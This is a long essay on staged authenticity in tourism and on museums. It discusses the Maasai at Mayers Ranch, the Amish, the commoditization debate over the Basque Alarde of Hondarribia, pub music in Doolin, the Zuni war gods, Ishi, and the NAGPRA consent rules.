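In "Maasai on the Lawn" (1994), Bruner and Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett studied an elaborately staged tourist site, a ranch in Kenya owned by the Mayers, a British settler family. Young Maasai men danced there for tourists, who walked through Maasai huts, took photographs, bought souvenirs and had tea on the family's lawn. The performers had to keep their watches, T-shirts and radios out of sight.

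The dancers were Maasai, as the tourists believed, and some did live on the ranch. The staging misled the tourists mainly about the period. It presented men who owned radios as if they lived before radio existed, and visitors were then invited to tea with the settlers.

A post on the blog Everyday Anthropology, *Maasai Tourist Experiences, The New Colonialism or East African Pastoralist Adaptation* (2012), says the performers got access to land and water, a regular income to spend on food and cattle, and all the profits from the spears and jewellery they sold. The spears were different from those the Maasai used themselves. The blogger admits that the ranch looked a bit like a zoo, but doubts that the Mayers simply dominated the Maasai, who could use the arrangement to keep raising livestock instead of moving to a city.

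That is a reasonable explanation of why the men took the work, but the Mayers still owned the land. According to the same post, several tour groups complained that the show was colonial, and the Kenyan parliament took notice of the ranch. The Mayers said that many Kenyans thought a dance on a European homestead implied a paternalistic relationship that had no place in modern Kenya. The ranch closed in the late 1980s.

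When Bruner returned in 1995, the Mayers told him that some of the former performers had gone to perform in the city and others had entered the sex trade, mainly with European women. The Mayers had an interest in making the closure look harmful, but the performers had presumably lost access to the land. Nothing in this account suggests that they had a say in the closure.

Maasai own some of the sites Kelliher studied near the Masai Mara, including a homestay. Tourists come to the reserve to see its "big five" animals, and one man told her that the Maasai made it the "Big Six". The people she worked with used some of foreigners' images of them and resisted others, and they spent the income on basic needs, schooling and their herds. Their shows may be no more accurate than the one at Mayers Ranch, but the Maasai have more control over them.

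Santa Fe, New Mexico, is a smaller example of somebody else having that control. MacCannell recalls an ordinance there that required Native American women selling jewellery and pottery in the plaza to sit on blankets on the ground. They had been using folding chairs and tables, which the white city council considered inauthentic. Some of the older women could not get down to the ground and up again. The women had no need for the blankets, which the council required to fit its idea of what visitors expected.

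### A back region of one's own

Staging can also serve the people on display by giving visitors somewhere else to go. Roy Buck made this argument in "Boundary Maintenance Revisited" (1978) about the Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, a Protestant community who keep apart from the surrounding society and limit their use of modern technology. "Boundary maintenance" means the ways a group keeps itself separate from outsiders. Buck found that tourist businesses kept visitors occupied with staged attractions, which kept them away from Amish community life.

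The county still has plenty of such attractions. The Amish America blog post *Amish Tourism* describes the restaurants, buggy rides and other businesses along Highway 30. The industry dates from the 1930s and 1940s. The blogger once went to a theatre about the Amish with a curious Amish friend, and the blogger enjoyed it.

Apchain suggested to MacCannell that staged authenticity is largely a defence of this kind, and MacCannell agreed that he hadn't emphasized it enough. A false back region can protect ordinary relationships from tourists who would otherwise go looking for them. For example, a family that shows visitors a model kitchen can eat undisturbed in its real one. A superlie is bad for visitors because it deceives them, but that deception may also make it useful to the host.

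The Amish case does not show how much the attractions protect the Amish. If Lancaster County had no theatres or buggy rides, the same number of tourists would probably have bothered more farmers, but fewer tourists might have come. The Amish also have other ways to keep apart, such as their own dialect, schools and church discipline, and these may explain more of their survival than the tourist trade does.

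The boundary has also moved since Buck wrote. Graybill's *Amish Women, Business Sense* studOld Order Amish and Mennonite women in the county's tourist market, some of whom served meals in their own homes. Their businesses sometimes extended their traditional roles and sometimes departed from them. *Are the Amish Becoming More Like the Hutterites?*, a review of research on the Amish and another religious community, concludes that both groups are surviving while their identities change, partly because they adjust their boundaries. The Amish have taken up small businesses but kept their traditional social arrangements. A woman who opens her dining room to tourists gives up some privacy, but she still controls the room if she can close it to them again.

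Distance can keep tourists out of performers' homes, as a staged attraction can. Nakamura, in *"Fake" Dances and "Original" Bangles*, describes young men from the Samburu, a people related to the Maasai, who travel 800 kilometres to Kenya's coastal resorts to dance and sell beadwork.

A display can therefore protect a practice if its people still carry it on in a back region that they can close to visitors, but hiding their radios is not enough. MacCannell noted that maintaining a false back takes performers at least as much effort as maintaining a false front, and that tourists may take no interest in what people actually do. If only the staged version earns money, people may stop finding time for the practice itself.

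Outsiders will also have trouble telling when a practice has ended and only the display remains. MacCannell claims that staged authenticity requires real back regions, because otherwise nobody would believe in them. But the belief could last long after the practice has ended. When a performer says that the real ceremony takes place elsewhere and that visitors may not see it, she may be protecting a living ceremony or only the reputation of one that has ended. Outsiders may have to accept not knowing, because requiring a community to prove that it has a private life would make that life less private.

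Some practices cannot take place in private. In the Basque ritual of the Alarde, a whole town takes part in the street, so participants cannot send visitors to a staged version and keep the real one to themselves.

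## Whether selling a ritual destroys its meaning

Every 8 September, the men of Hondarribia, a Basque town on Spain's border with France, march through the streets with shotguns, fifes and drums in a parade called the Alarde. Most of the women watch from the pavement. In the 1970s an American anthropologist concluded that tourism had killed the parade, but the townspeople still march, and for thirty years they have fought over who may join in.

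An order to perform for visitors might harm dancers, though a visitor's misunderstanding of the dance does not. The Alarde became a well-known example because somebody gave such an order.

### From a siege to a tourist event

French troops besieged the town for sixty-nine days in 1638. *Las mujeres y los alardes de Hondarribia e Irún* (Bullen, 1997) cites a siege diary that records only seven hundred people inside the walls able to bear arms. The townspeople promised the Virgin of Guadalupe a yearly procession if she saved them. The siege ended on 7 September, the eve of the feast of the Virgin's birth, and the town held the first Alarde a year later. Its military form was older. Towns in the province had held yearly musters since the mid-fifteenth century to check that every man between eighteen and sixty had a weapon and could use it.

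Davydd Greenwood's "Culture by the Pound" (1977) describes what the Franco dictatorship did with the Alarde, and he retold the story briefly in Cultural Survival's *Cultural "Authenticity"*. The Ministry of Information and Tourism found the parade picturesque and put it on a list of tourist events. Spectators couldn't see much in the cramped streets of the walled town, so the Ministry ordered the residents to repeat the ceremony. Greenwood wrote that this "effectively killed the Alarde". He reported that nearly everyone in the town felt they had lost something of great value, though nobody could quite say what.

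The NEXT's *The Alarde* quotes a later account by the geographer Robert Sack, who took the case from Erik Cohen. In Sack's account, the residents had to perform twice in one day and lost interest, and the town council considered paying them to take part.

Greenwood used the case to introduce the idea of commoditization, which means turning a practice into something supplied for money or for visitors. His argument runs roughly as follows:

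1. The Alarde had meaning for the townspeople because they performed it by themselves and for themselves. It recalled a time when they had stood together despite class divisions and private quarrels.
2. The Ministry's order turned it into a spectacle for outsiders.
3. People who perform a spectacle for outsiders are no longer performing for themselves.
4. The Alarde therefore lost its meaning.

The third premise is too strong. Footballers play in front of fifty thousand strangers and still want to win. Greenwood himself said that rituals in many parts of the world include both performances for participants and spectacles for wider audiences. He therefore needed to show that the new purpose had replaced the old one in this town.

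If residents lost interest in the ritual, or the council had to consider paying people to take part, that would be good evidence that the ritual had lost its meaning. The residents' consternation is harder to interpret. They may be upset because the ritual has died, or because somebody is interfering with a ritual that matters to them as much as ever.

Calling this a sale is also odd, because the Ministry gave an order and the only payment anyone proposed would have gone to the marchers. Sack thought payment might destroy the ritual's meaning, but might also change or enrich it. The case is mainly evidence about outside control and leaves the effect of money fairly open.

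### Two parades a day

The Alarde still takes place twice a day, but probably not because the Ministry's order is still in force. Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia's *Hondarribia* (2003) describes the two marches as legs of one journey. In the morning the companies leave the main square, march along the Calle Mayor and break up at Saindua, a chapel, before they regroup at the sanctuary of Guadalupe. In the afternoon they march from Saindua back to the square.

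An afternoon parade also has a precedent more than three hundred years older than the Ministry. In a description of the first Alarde that Bullen cites, the town clerk, Pedro Jiménez, says that after the procession of 1639 people repeated the parade that afternoon as a kind of carnival, disguised in whatever they could invent.

One document from 1639 can't show that the town held an afternoon parade every year afterwards. The Ministry may also have demanded an extra performance inside the walls, which the town later dropped. But the present timetable is not evidence that tourism reshaped the day. A second performance alone also can't make the ritual meaningless, since the survivors of the siege held one themselves. If the Ministry's repeat did damage, it must be because officials imposed it for spectators.

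The clerk's description also complicates the first premise, that the Alarde was a ritual by and for the town. Besides soldiers and officials, he recorded the rest of the population carrying weapons and torches, and children singing praises to the Virgin. By the time Greenwood wrote, the soldiers were all men. They performed the ritual on behalf of the town's women, some of whom had begun to be unhappy with this.

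### Who may march

Each company of the traditional Alarde includes one woman, the *cantinera*, who carries a small barrel instead of a gun. The company chooses a different young woman for the role every year. Bullen, relying on histories of the similar parade in neighbouring Irun, dates the role to 1881.

In 1993 a group of women in Hondarribia proposed that women be free to march as soldiers too. Women in Irun took up the idea, and on 30 June 1996 about fifty of them joined that town's Alarde in red berets and black jackets, with shotguns on their shoulders. Bullen describes spectators shouting at them to get out. Thousands of soldiers broke ranks to protest, and some brandished their guns and threw stones and spent cartridges. The women eventually withdrew. That September women joined the Alarde in Hondarribia without permission and also faced violence. Over the following years opponents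 sent threatening letters, boycotted shops and shunned neighbours.

The town divided into supporters of the traditional parade, known as *betiko* ("as always"), and supporters of a mixed company, Jaizkibel. Women took both sides. An all-female committee defends the traditional Alarde, and chose a name meaning "women of Hondarribia" to show that the women on the other side did not speak for them.

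Both sides used the siege as evidence. According to the diary, on the third day about a hundred women put on men's clothes, took up lances and guns, and asked the governor to let them defend part of the walls. He refused but praised their courage. In 1995 the captain of one company told Bullen that the women had been given enough to do looking after the wounded, and that women now had enough to do looking after the men in the parade. The diary also describes women carrying stones and gunpowder to the walls under fire, and lists some of them among the dead and wounded.

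Bullen sides with the women who want to march. She points out that residents have changed the Alarde many times, and asks why opponents think this one change would destroy it. Her history refutes the claim that the parade has never changed, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept a particular change, since people with authority over a practice can also refuse to alter it. In Hondarribia, the residents disagree about who has that authority.

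The two sides have not settled their dispute. Orain's *El Alarde tradicional de Hondarribia acusa al Ayuntamiento de "polarizar posturas"* (2026) reports that the council, Jaizkibel and the association behind the traditional parade agreed to mediation in October 2025. The association later withdrew, complaining that the council had prepared a separate process without its knowledge. It suggested that the two sides agree to disagree and negotiate only parade times and routes.

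The traditional parade and Jaizkibel marched separately again in September 2026. Orain's *Hondarribia celebra un Alarde marcado por 30 años de división* (2026) reports that the traditional parade had twenty companies and set off an hour after Jaizkibel. About a thousand people marched with Jaizkibel, according to Europa Press' *Jaizkibel desfila sin incidentes en Hondarribia (Gipuzkoa)*. Many spectators applauded and some turned their backs. It was only the third year that Jaizkibel could march as a company. Before that, it had to register as a demonstration.

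Bidasoa Turismo, the local tourist office, advertises the Alarde as "a folkloric performance". Tourists still come to watch, but neither side in the dispute seems to care much what they think.

### Whether a new meaning replaced the old one

People do not usually boycott a neighbour's shop for years over a ritual that has lost its meaning, so Greenwood's diagnosis looks wrong. Two arguments in his defence still deserve an answer.

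The women of Jaizkibel seem to value the parade itself, as well as the equal right to join it. They have certainly argued from rights, and Basque public bodies have supported them on those grounds. If the dispute were only about equality, it could have started over anything. A woman may fight to join a golf club she finds dull simply because it won't admit her. But the women of Jaizkibel have also copied the parade they want to join. Their company has its own captain and *cantinera*, and in 2026 it let its members march in the dress of whichever traditional company they felt they belonged to, because it regards those colours as everyone's inheritance.

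The other reply is that the old Alarde did die, and that a new one with a different meaning replaced it and kept the uniforms. Greenwood described a ritual about the town standing together, but the present Alarde takes place at two different times of the morning and displays the town's division every year. Greenwood came close to this reply himself when he added an epilogue to the 1989 republication of "Culture by the Pound", saying that the Alarde had acquired political significance in the contest over regional rights in Spain.

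This has some merit, but the Alarde mattered to people before the women's dispute could have revived it. A *cantinera*'s father and brothers went round their dining clubs collecting votes for her. One woman told Bullen that the family might spend 300,000 to 500,000 pesetas (about 1,800 to 3,000 euros) on clothes, photographs and hospitality. Some reportedly borrowed the money, which families do not ordinarily do for a show that a ministry has forced on them.

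The participants also pass on knowledge that nobody would need if the ritual were only a display. A *cantinera* learns from earlier ones not to take her boots off at lunch, because her feet will have swollen and she won't get the boots back on for the afternoon. Instead, she wraps the boots in plastic bags and puts her feet in a basin of ice with the boots still on.

Interest may still have collapsed after the Ministry's order and recovered before the 1990s. In that case, Greenwood accurately reported what he saw and was wrong only to treat the collapse as final. The ritual's purpose also seems to have partly changed. Traditionalists still march to honour the ancestors who endured the siege, while some members of Jaizkibel value the parade more as something the town does together than as a tradition. Residents themselves badly damaged the hope of unity in an argument about women, and the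 evidence does not show that tourism caused that argument.

If the townspeople have given the Alarde a new meaning, as people with a living practice often do, then the ritual was changed rather than killed.

Greenwood's shorter article contains most of what he needed to correct himself. He argues that all viable cultures constantly make themselves up and that, in a general sense, all culture is "staged authenticity", so it is useless to call tourism destructive just because it involves staging. Yet he still says that the Ministry killed the Alarde. If cultures are always remaking themselves, he needs a reason to count this particular change as a death.

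The best reason he could give is in his own description of the ritual as "expropriated" from the townspeople. An outside authority remade it for its own ends without asking them. This argument is better than the one about spectacle because it identifies a wrong the residents suffered even if they still cared about the Alarde. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because people can regain control of a ritual that was taken from them if they have kept it going or can remember how to perform it.

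### Vodou on stage and the clubs of Bermuda

Greenwood discussed two other cases alongside the Alarde. The first came from Suze Mathieu, who compared Vodou ceremonies in the Haitian countryside with the Vodou dancing that urban troupes performed for tourists and city people. A rural ceremony could involve hundreds of people and last many hours. The urban version had to be brief, with obvious and even exaggerated cues, and impresarios developed their own costumes and choreography for it.

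This condensation, the shortening and simplifying of a practice to fit a stage, a schedule or a tour, changed the dances a good deal. But the paid shows had not replaced the rural ceremonies, which remained strongly religious and communal, although foreigners sponsored some of them. Greenwood also thought that the troupe leaders wanted to convey something of Vodou's meaning and beauty, and that their audiences gained something from it.

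The rural worshippers did not have to shorten anything, because somebody else had made a separate show for the city. The people of Hondarribia had only one parade, held on one day in narrow streets, and the Ministry wanted that parade. Greenwood said only that the two kinds of Vodou coexisted "for the moment at least". A troupe that paid well enough could presumably draw the best drummers away from the countryside, and then the separation would protect the ceremonies less.

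His other case was Frank Manning's study of Black clubs in Bermuda. The clubs grew out of "friendly societies", whose members helped one another in hard times, and became places of recreation and some opulence where Black Bermudians could enjoy a proud and sophisticated style of life. Much of the money came from tourism, and encounters with tourists influenced the members' tastes. Manning attributed the happy result to relatively relaxed race relations, careful government planning, and the fact that Black Bermudians did not regard themselves as the tourists' servants.

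Members of the Bermuda clubs earned money from tourists and spent it on something they did for themselves. The clubs were not selling a ritual, so the case is weak evidence about what selling one does to its meaning. It does show that tourism can pay for a culture without people performing it for tourists.

It also shows that whether a change counts as a loss depends heavily on what the observer values. The clubs had apparently moved from mutual aid towards leisure, a large change of purpose. An anthropologist who had admired the friendly societies might have described this as the loss of a tradition. Greenwood counted the clubs as cultural revitalization, presumably because the members had made the change themselves and liked it.

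### Orders, money and control

Greenwood declined to draw a general rule from his three cases. He denied that foreign businesses were always worse than local ones, or that mass tourism was always worse than elite tourism, and he noted that inequality of power and wealth does not always cause trouble. He thought advice on tourism policy would be "unjustifiable guesswork" until researchers knew more. His caution is fair given only three cases, but they do suggest what to study.

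As with the museum's staged wedding, the most important factor is probably whether people still practice the ritual elsewhere, as they did in rural Haiti. If the show is the only version left, its meaning depends on who runs it.

An outside order to perform a ritual is a bad sign, but it doesn't necessarily destroy the ritual's meaning. The Ministry could order the Alarde because it belonged to a dictatorship, and the residents had little chance to refuse. When the dictatorship ended in the 1970s, the residents still had the uniforms, the tune, the route and enough people who wanted to march, so they could continue the parade and quarrel about it for their own reasons. They might have had less to recover if the Ministry had kept its power for three generations.

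Whether a ritual keeps its meaning depends less on payment than on the power that comes with it. Kaul argues this in *The limits of commodification in traditional Irish music sessions* (2007), based on fourteen months of fieldwork in Doolin, a village in the west of Ireland that tourists visit for its pub music. Doolin's musicians had always received food, drink or a little cash for playing, although critics would expect money to have spoiled the sessions. The pub session itself is fairly new. Irish emigrants in London began playing in pubs when they could no longer play in their flats without disturbing the neighbours, and the custom spread through Ireland after the Second World War.

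Publicans now pay three or four musicians to make sure a session happens. Typically a publican hires one musician, who chooses the others. They sit in a circle facing one another, and anyone skilled or confident enough may join in. Kaul calls paying the musicians commercialization, by which he means that money has entered the activity. He reserves "commodification", his word for commoditization, for cases in which market value becomes the main value of a thing and its producers lose control of it. His test is whether the musicians can choose what to play, how to play it and how to present it, and in Doolin they mostly could.

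Kaul's distinction improves on Greenwood's because it explains how people can take money for a practice without giving it up. It also suggests that if the council had ever paid the marchers, the wages might not have ruined the Alarde, as long as the marchers kept running the parade.

But when performers control a practice, that does not protect everyone else who used it. Before the crowds came, people in Doolin danced to this music. Musicians and dancers depended on each other, and Kaul reports that this tie weakened greatly as musicians came to depend on publicans and visitors instead. The pubs filled with people who had come to listen, which left no room to dance, though nobody had ordered the dancers to stop.

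## Museums: keeping the objects and losing their use

If a collector bought a fiddle from a musician in Doolin and put it in a glass case, it would probably outlast every other fiddle in the village, but nobody would play it. Museums keep many objects this way. The loss to the people who used an object depends on what they did with it and whether they can make another.

### How an object becomes ethnographic

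In *Destination Culture* (1998), Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett, who had studied Mayers Ranch with Bruner, argued that ethnographers make ethnographic objects by choosing a piece of somebody's life, detaching it and carrying it away. The museum then gives a pot a number, a label and a place among other pots. From then on, what the pot can hold matters less than what visitors can learn from it about the people who made it.

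An object doesn't have to look remarkable to be exhibited. Kirshenblatt-Gimblett begins *Przedmioty etnografii*, the Polish translation of a chapter from the book, with a list of things that people have exhibited with full dignity, including moon rocks, dust from Jerusalem, and strips of meat dried as the Hidatsa, a people of the northern Plains, dried it before 1918. Visitors would need a label to tell the Jerusalem dust from ordinary dust.

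A curator also has to decide how much of the surroundings to include. Kirshenblatt-Gimblett's example is a teacup. The curator could add the saucer, then the tea, the spoon, the table and the rug, with no obvious place to stop. An "in context" display keeps the cup mostly isolated and explains it through labels, charts and other cups. An "in situ" display reconstructs some of the setting, as in a furnished room or a model village. Visitors who see an isolated cup mostly learn how the curator classifies cups. A furnished room is more vivid, but it looks complete, so visitors may forget that a curator chose everything in it. Both displays leave out the cup's use, since nobody drinks tea from it.

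What an object loses also depends on the kind of museum. In *On Collecting Art and Culture*, Clifford (1988) describes how Western collectors since about 1900 have sorted non-Western objects into cultural artifacts and works of art. An ethnographic museum may show a mask beside spoons and spears from the same people, without naming the carver. An art museum treats a sculpture as one person's creation and ignores its place in everyday life. Both pay little attention to an object's religious power. Clifford asks what an altarpiece loses when it leaves a working church. A priest no longer says Mass in front of it, though the painting may be just as beautiful in a gallery and easier for historians to study.

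### What salvage collectors left out

Many museum collections come from salvage ethnography, the recording and collecting of a culture in the belief that it is about to vanish. In "Ethnographic Salvage and the Shaping of Anthropology" (1970), Jacob Gruber traced this urgency to Britain in the 1830s, when reformers and scholars began to expect colonization to wipe out many peoples. He argued that the urgency shaped anthropologists' work for generations. Collectors in a hurry gathered what they could carry or write down, which made cultures look like lists of separate items.

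The collectors were often right that people were dying and customs were ending. But someone who wants to record a culture before outsiders change it will look for whatever seems least changed. They will prefer an old basket to the iron kettle beside it, and may not see a petition to the governor as part of the culture.

Clifford's best example is a letter Margaret Mead sent from New Guinea in 1932. She reported that she and Reo Fortune were "just completing a culture" of a mountain group who had no name for themselves. They annoyed her by borrowing scraps of magic and ghost belief from all over the Pacific. She joked about a picture of one of them reading the index to *The Golden Bough*, James Frazer's huge survey of myth and ritual, to check that they had missed nothing. Their willingness to borrow may have been one of the most interesting things about them, and Mead did at least record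 it. She and Fortune also avoided groups she called "badly missionized". Clifford observes that Melanesians who became Christians for their own reasons did not seem worth salvaging.

Clifford concludes that collectors produce authenticity by taking objects and customs out of their current historical situation. This can hurt the people whose objects they collect. If a museum shows a tribe without trade, churches or politics, the tribe's living members, who have all three, may look like poor copies. Elsewhere in the same book, Clifford describes a 1977 trial in Boston where the Mashpee Wampanoag of Cape Cod had to convince a jury that they were a tribe. The Mashpee lost, after their opponents emphasized how far they had adopted their neighbours' ways.

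Johannes Fabian found the same fault in how anthropologists write. In *Time and the Other* (1983), he pointed out that anthropologists in the field share the present with the people they study, and could not talk to them otherwise, but once home they write as if those people belonged to an earlier age. Fabian called this the "denial of coevalness" ("coeval" means existing at the same time). One form is the "ethnographic present", as in "the men hunt with bows". That description can leave out that one of the men has just come back from a job in a mine.

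Describing a people in the present tense makes them seem to belong to an earlier age only if the reader already ranks peoples from early to advanced. Nobody reads "the French eat late" and places the French in the distant past. Nineteenth-century museums taught visitors to rank peoples this way. Clifford describes how they arranged exotic objects as evidence of earlier stages of human development leading up to Europe's present.

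### The Zuni war gods

Zuni carvings of the Ahayu:da are one of the clearest cases of objects that a museum cannot preserve without defeating their purpose. The Zuni are a Pueblo people of western New Mexico, and the Ahayu:da are twin gods who protect them. Outsiders usually call them war gods. Each winter, the Deer Clan carves an image of the elder brother and the Bear Clan carves one of the younger. Religious leaders install the new images at shrines around the pueblo and lay the previous ones on a pile of older ones. There the older gods continue to protect the Zuni while the sun and rain wear them away.

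From the late nineteenth century, collectors took many Ahayu:da from Zuni shrines, and museums protected them from damp, insects and light. A conservator would regard a century without decay as a success, but to the Zuni it meant that the god had been away from its post all that time.

The Zuni went on carving, so the museums had not ended the practice. In terms of the five questions, the activity still had its purpose, its standards and people who learned it by taking part. But the Zuni had lost their authority over what happened to the images afterwards, and they thought this could have serious consequences. Edmund Ladd, a Zuni anthropologist, describes how religious elders looked for an explanation for the earthquakes, floods and wars of recent times. Leaders of the Deer and Bear clans agreed that the cause might be the twin gods' captivity in museums, because the gods were powerful and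 mischievous and nobody now controlled them. A curator can see a reason to return the images without believing this, just as an atheist can see why a family wants a body back for burial.

In 1978 Zuni leaders stopped the auction of an Ahayu:da in New York and began asking museums to return others. The Denver Art Museum resisted at first but returned its Ahayu:da in 1980. Talks with the Smithsonian Institution took until 1987. *The Return of the Ahayu:da* (Merrill, Ladd and colleagues, 1993) draws lessons for other museums from the Smithsonian case. By the early 1990s, the Zuni had recovered more than sixty Ahayu:da.

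The museums had serious arguments for keeping the Ahayu:da. Trustees hold a collection for the public and cannot give it away to whoever asks. Many museums had bought their Ahayu:da or accepted them as gifts in good faith. They worried that one return would lead to claims for everything else. They also expected that any they returned would rot or be stolen.

The Zuni replied to the arguments about ownership that an Ahayu:da belongs to the whole community, so no individual ever had the right to sell one or give it away. If so, the museums had never owned them, and the trustees were not giving away public property. This also answers much of the worry about precedent, because most museum objects once belonged to someone who was free to sell them.

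The argument about rot holds only if the museum and the Zuni wanted to preserve the same thing. A museum that wants to keep a piece of carved wood as evidence has good reason to stop it from decaying, but a museum that says it is preserving Zuni religion has to let the wood decay.

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that someone had stolen three war gods from a shrine on the reservation the previous December, and one source had heard that they might fetch $80,000 to $100,000 each in Europe. The Zuni built an enclosure to protect the returned gods from theft, but left it open to the weather so that the gods could decay.

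The Zuni also changed their minds about publicity. They had disliked newspaper photographs of the Ahayu:da, but around 1991 a collector saw one, realized what he owned and contacted the pueblo to return it. The Zuni then began to publicize each return. If a museum had published such photographs against their wishes, readers would have seen the same image, but the Zuni would not have made that choice.

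In *Repatriation of Ahayu:da*, Ferguson recalls interviewing the Zuni Tribal Council in April 1990, about six months before Congress passed the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA). He writes that the Ahayu:da, or war gods, became a model example of what the law calls cultural patrimony, property so central to a group that no member can give it away. Returns continued for many years. When Albion College in Michigan gave back an Ahayu:da, the college's president acknowledged that its return had taken several decades.

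### People on display

Museums have also exhibited people. In August 1911 a starving man walked out of the hills near Oroville, in northern California. Settlers had killed nearly all of his people, the Yahi, and he had spent decades in hiding with a few relatives, who had all since died or disappeared. The anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Thomas Waterman took him to live at the University of California's museum in San Francisco. He never told them his name, so Kroeber called him Ishi, which means "man" in his language.

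On Sundays, crowds watched Ishi make fire and chip arrowheads. He also worked as a paid assistant at the museum, went shopping and visited friends. Theodora Kroeber's *Ishi in Two Worlds* (1961) describes an early attempt to photograph him in animal skins. The photographers wanted him as he would have looked before he met them, but he refused to take off his overalls because he had noticed that nobody else went without them.

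Ishi's demonstrations were displays, since he didn't need a fire in a heated museum, but his skill was real. Saxton Pope, a surgeon at the neighbouring medical school, became his friend and learned from him how to make and shoot a bow. They hunted together, and Pope's later writing helped start modern American bowhunting. By practising with Ishi, Pope learned some of what Sunday visitors could only watch. But Ishi had no other native speaker of Yahi to talk to, and nobody to marry or bury in the Yahi way. Settlers had destroyed those parts of his life before the museum took him in.

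Ishi had been able to refuse a photograph, but after he died of tuberculosis in 1916, the museum's staff and their colleagues decided what to do with his body. He had disliked the idea of cutting up the dead, and Kroeber wrote from New York to try to prevent an autopsy. Doctors performed one anyway and kept the brain, which Kroeber then sent to the Smithsonian. The Smithsonian gave it to the Redding Rancheria and the Pit River Tribe in 2000.

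James Luna, an artist from the Luiseño people of southern California, responded to such exhibits in *Artifact Piece* (1985–87) by lying in a display case at the Museum of Man in San Diego. He surrounded himself with personal belongings and with labels about his scars. Some of the belongings were recent ones that a salvage collector would not have taken.

Artur Hazelius took reconstruction much further at Skansen, the open-air museum he founded in Stockholm in 1891. As industry and emigration changed the Swedish countryside, he moved whole farm buildings to a hill in the city. Staff in regional dress looked after them, musicians played, and Sami people from the far north lived there with reindeer. Fabian's criticism applies unevenly here. Many visitors had parents or grandparents from farms like these, so they had little reason to think of farmers as another stage of humanity, but they may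 have seen the Sami quite differently.

Skansen's farmhouses are used mostly for display, but couples still marry in its eighteenth-century wooden church, which came from Seglora, in western Sweden, after the parish had built a new one. Clifford asked what an altarpiece loses when it leaves a working church, whereas Skansen took the whole building and kept it in use as a church.

### What the collections save

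Curators can point out that much of this evidence would not exist without collectors. Kroeber and his colleagues recorded Ishi's songs and stories on wax cylinders, and nobody else could have supplied them after Ishi died in 1916. A collection biased towards old-looking baskets can still be good evidence about baskets, and makers study old baskets and canoes to recover techniques their families stopped using. Some communities have also revived languages from archives.

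How much credit a museum deserves for preserving an object depends on what would have happened to it otherwise. Archaeology Magazine's *Human Remains and Objects Repatriated to Chumash Indians* (2026) reports that museums at Yale and Harvard returned ancestral remains and belongings, the earliest collected in 1877, to the Santa Ynez Chumash of California after four years of work. The tribe will rebury the remains, keep objects for teaching and use the ceremonial items again. Those items evidently survived in usable condition, and the museums deserve some credit for that. But Kathleen Marshall, of the tribe's museum, said that collectors had stolen the ancestors and their belongings from their resting place, so the museums were protecting them from a danger that collectors had largely created. A museum would deserve more credit for preserving a basket that its owner sold in 1905 and would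 otherwise have worn out.

The strongest objection to returning material is that researchers and students lose access to it. In *Elizabeth Weiss*, an interview published by the news outlet Public, the anthropologist argues that forensic scientists and anatomists learn to read bones from the skeletal collections that museums are now giving up. This is a real loss, but students' need for skeletons doesn't establish a need for the skeletons of people whose descendants want them back.

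Public also gives examples of what it considers overreach, including a fragment of a Chinese bowl from a Spanish ship that sank off California in 1595. The museum at Berkeley files the fragment under Native California and has removed it from view. This classification could make sense, because an object can become part of a culture that didn't make it. If a Californian family had buried a relative with the bowl, for example, it would have become part of a Californian funeral. Another example, a copy of Jaime de Angulo's *Indian Tales* that the City of Redding bought for a museum library in 1981, is harder to explain because a library book has no obvious role in a ceremony.

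### The consent rule since 2024

American museums no longer decide these questions alone. Since 1990, NAGPRA has required museums that receive federal money to return certain Native American remains and objects, but many used its wording to delay returns. ProPublica's *America's Biggest Museums Fail to Return Native American Human Remains* found that ten institutions held about half of the unreturned remains. The Illinois State Museum, for example, had refused for decades to connect any remains from before 1673 to a living tribe.

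Since January 2024, the revised *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Regulations* (eCFR, 2023) have required museums to obtain "free, prior, and informed consent" from descendants, tribes or Native Hawaiian organizations before allowing anyone to exhibit, handle or study human remains or cultural items. "Cultural items" means funerary objects, sacred objects and cultural patrimony, so the rule does not cover every Native American pot or shirt. It also does not cover the Smithsonian, which has its own repatriation law.

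The regulations define a sacred object partly by its use: religious leaders must need it so that people can practise a traditional religion today. They also treat traditional knowledge as expert opinion in deciding which objects qualify. A curator who knows a rattle's age, material and maker may therefore still have to ask somebody else whether it is a sacred object.

Museums responded quickly, and some had clearly not asked before. Stephanie Mach, a Diné (Navajo) curator at Harvard, describes the response in the American Alliance of Museums' *Reflecting on Duty of Care* (2025). The Field Museum in Chicago covered cases with what looked like brown craft paper and blue painter's tape. The American Museum of Natural History in New York closed its Eastern Woodlands and Great Plains halls. Some visitors at Harvard were outraged that they could no longer see certain objects. Mach points out that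 Native visitors had long been outraged at seeing them. According to USET's *Tribal Testimony on 2024 NAGPRA Regulations* (2026), Mount Holyoke College put labels about the new rules in its empty cases and used the cases for teaching.

ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that the New York museum kept its Northwest Coast Hall open. In 1988, Clifford had hoped the museum would leave the old-fashioned hall alone because it preserved a moment in the history of collecting. The museum instead reworked it with Indigenous communities and curators and rededicated it in 2022. If the museum had left the hall as it was, it might have closed with the others.

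Consent also takes work, much of it done by the tribes. *NAGPRA in Archaeological Practice* (Haas, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) includes an account from the Osage Nation, which deals with more than 300 institutions. Some send it enormous collection reports and ask for a response within thirty days. The Osage office supports the rule, and museums that consult it properly have received information about their collections that they could not get elsewhere. But a small office answering hundreds of such requests may not be able to consider each one carefully, and its consent would then mean less.

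Museums have returned many Native ancestral remains, but the work is unfinished. ProPublica counted more than 10,300 ancestors returned in 2024. *NAGPRA Data Visualizations*, from Harvard's Peabody Museum, shows that by the end of 2025 the museum had returned more than half of the ancestors in its collection, with another 24 per cent in active consultation. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz Presses Museums and Universities to Quickly Return Native Ancestral Remains* (2026) announced letters to fifteen institutions, including Harvard, asking why they still held remains and objects that the law covers.

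Institutions have little to fear from the penalties so far. In *Repatriation Update*, McKeown (2025) told tribal preservation officers that the government had completed no investigation of a museum's failure to comply since 2016, although 73 allegations were pending. The penalties it had listed up to then totaled $59,111. Museums have until January 2029 to complete their inventories of remains and the funerary objects that belong with them.

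A returned object may not go back into use. Lee (2026), in *Speed Art Museum Returns 24 Native Artifacts to Oklahoma Tribes*, reports that a museum in Louisville, Kentucky, sent home a turtle amulet, a Cheyenne cradle board and several beaded bags in August 2026. The Cheyenne could carry a baby in the cradle board, copy it to make new ones, or put it behind glass in a museum of their own. Behind glass, it would be as unused as it was in Louisville, but the Cheyenne could take it out again.

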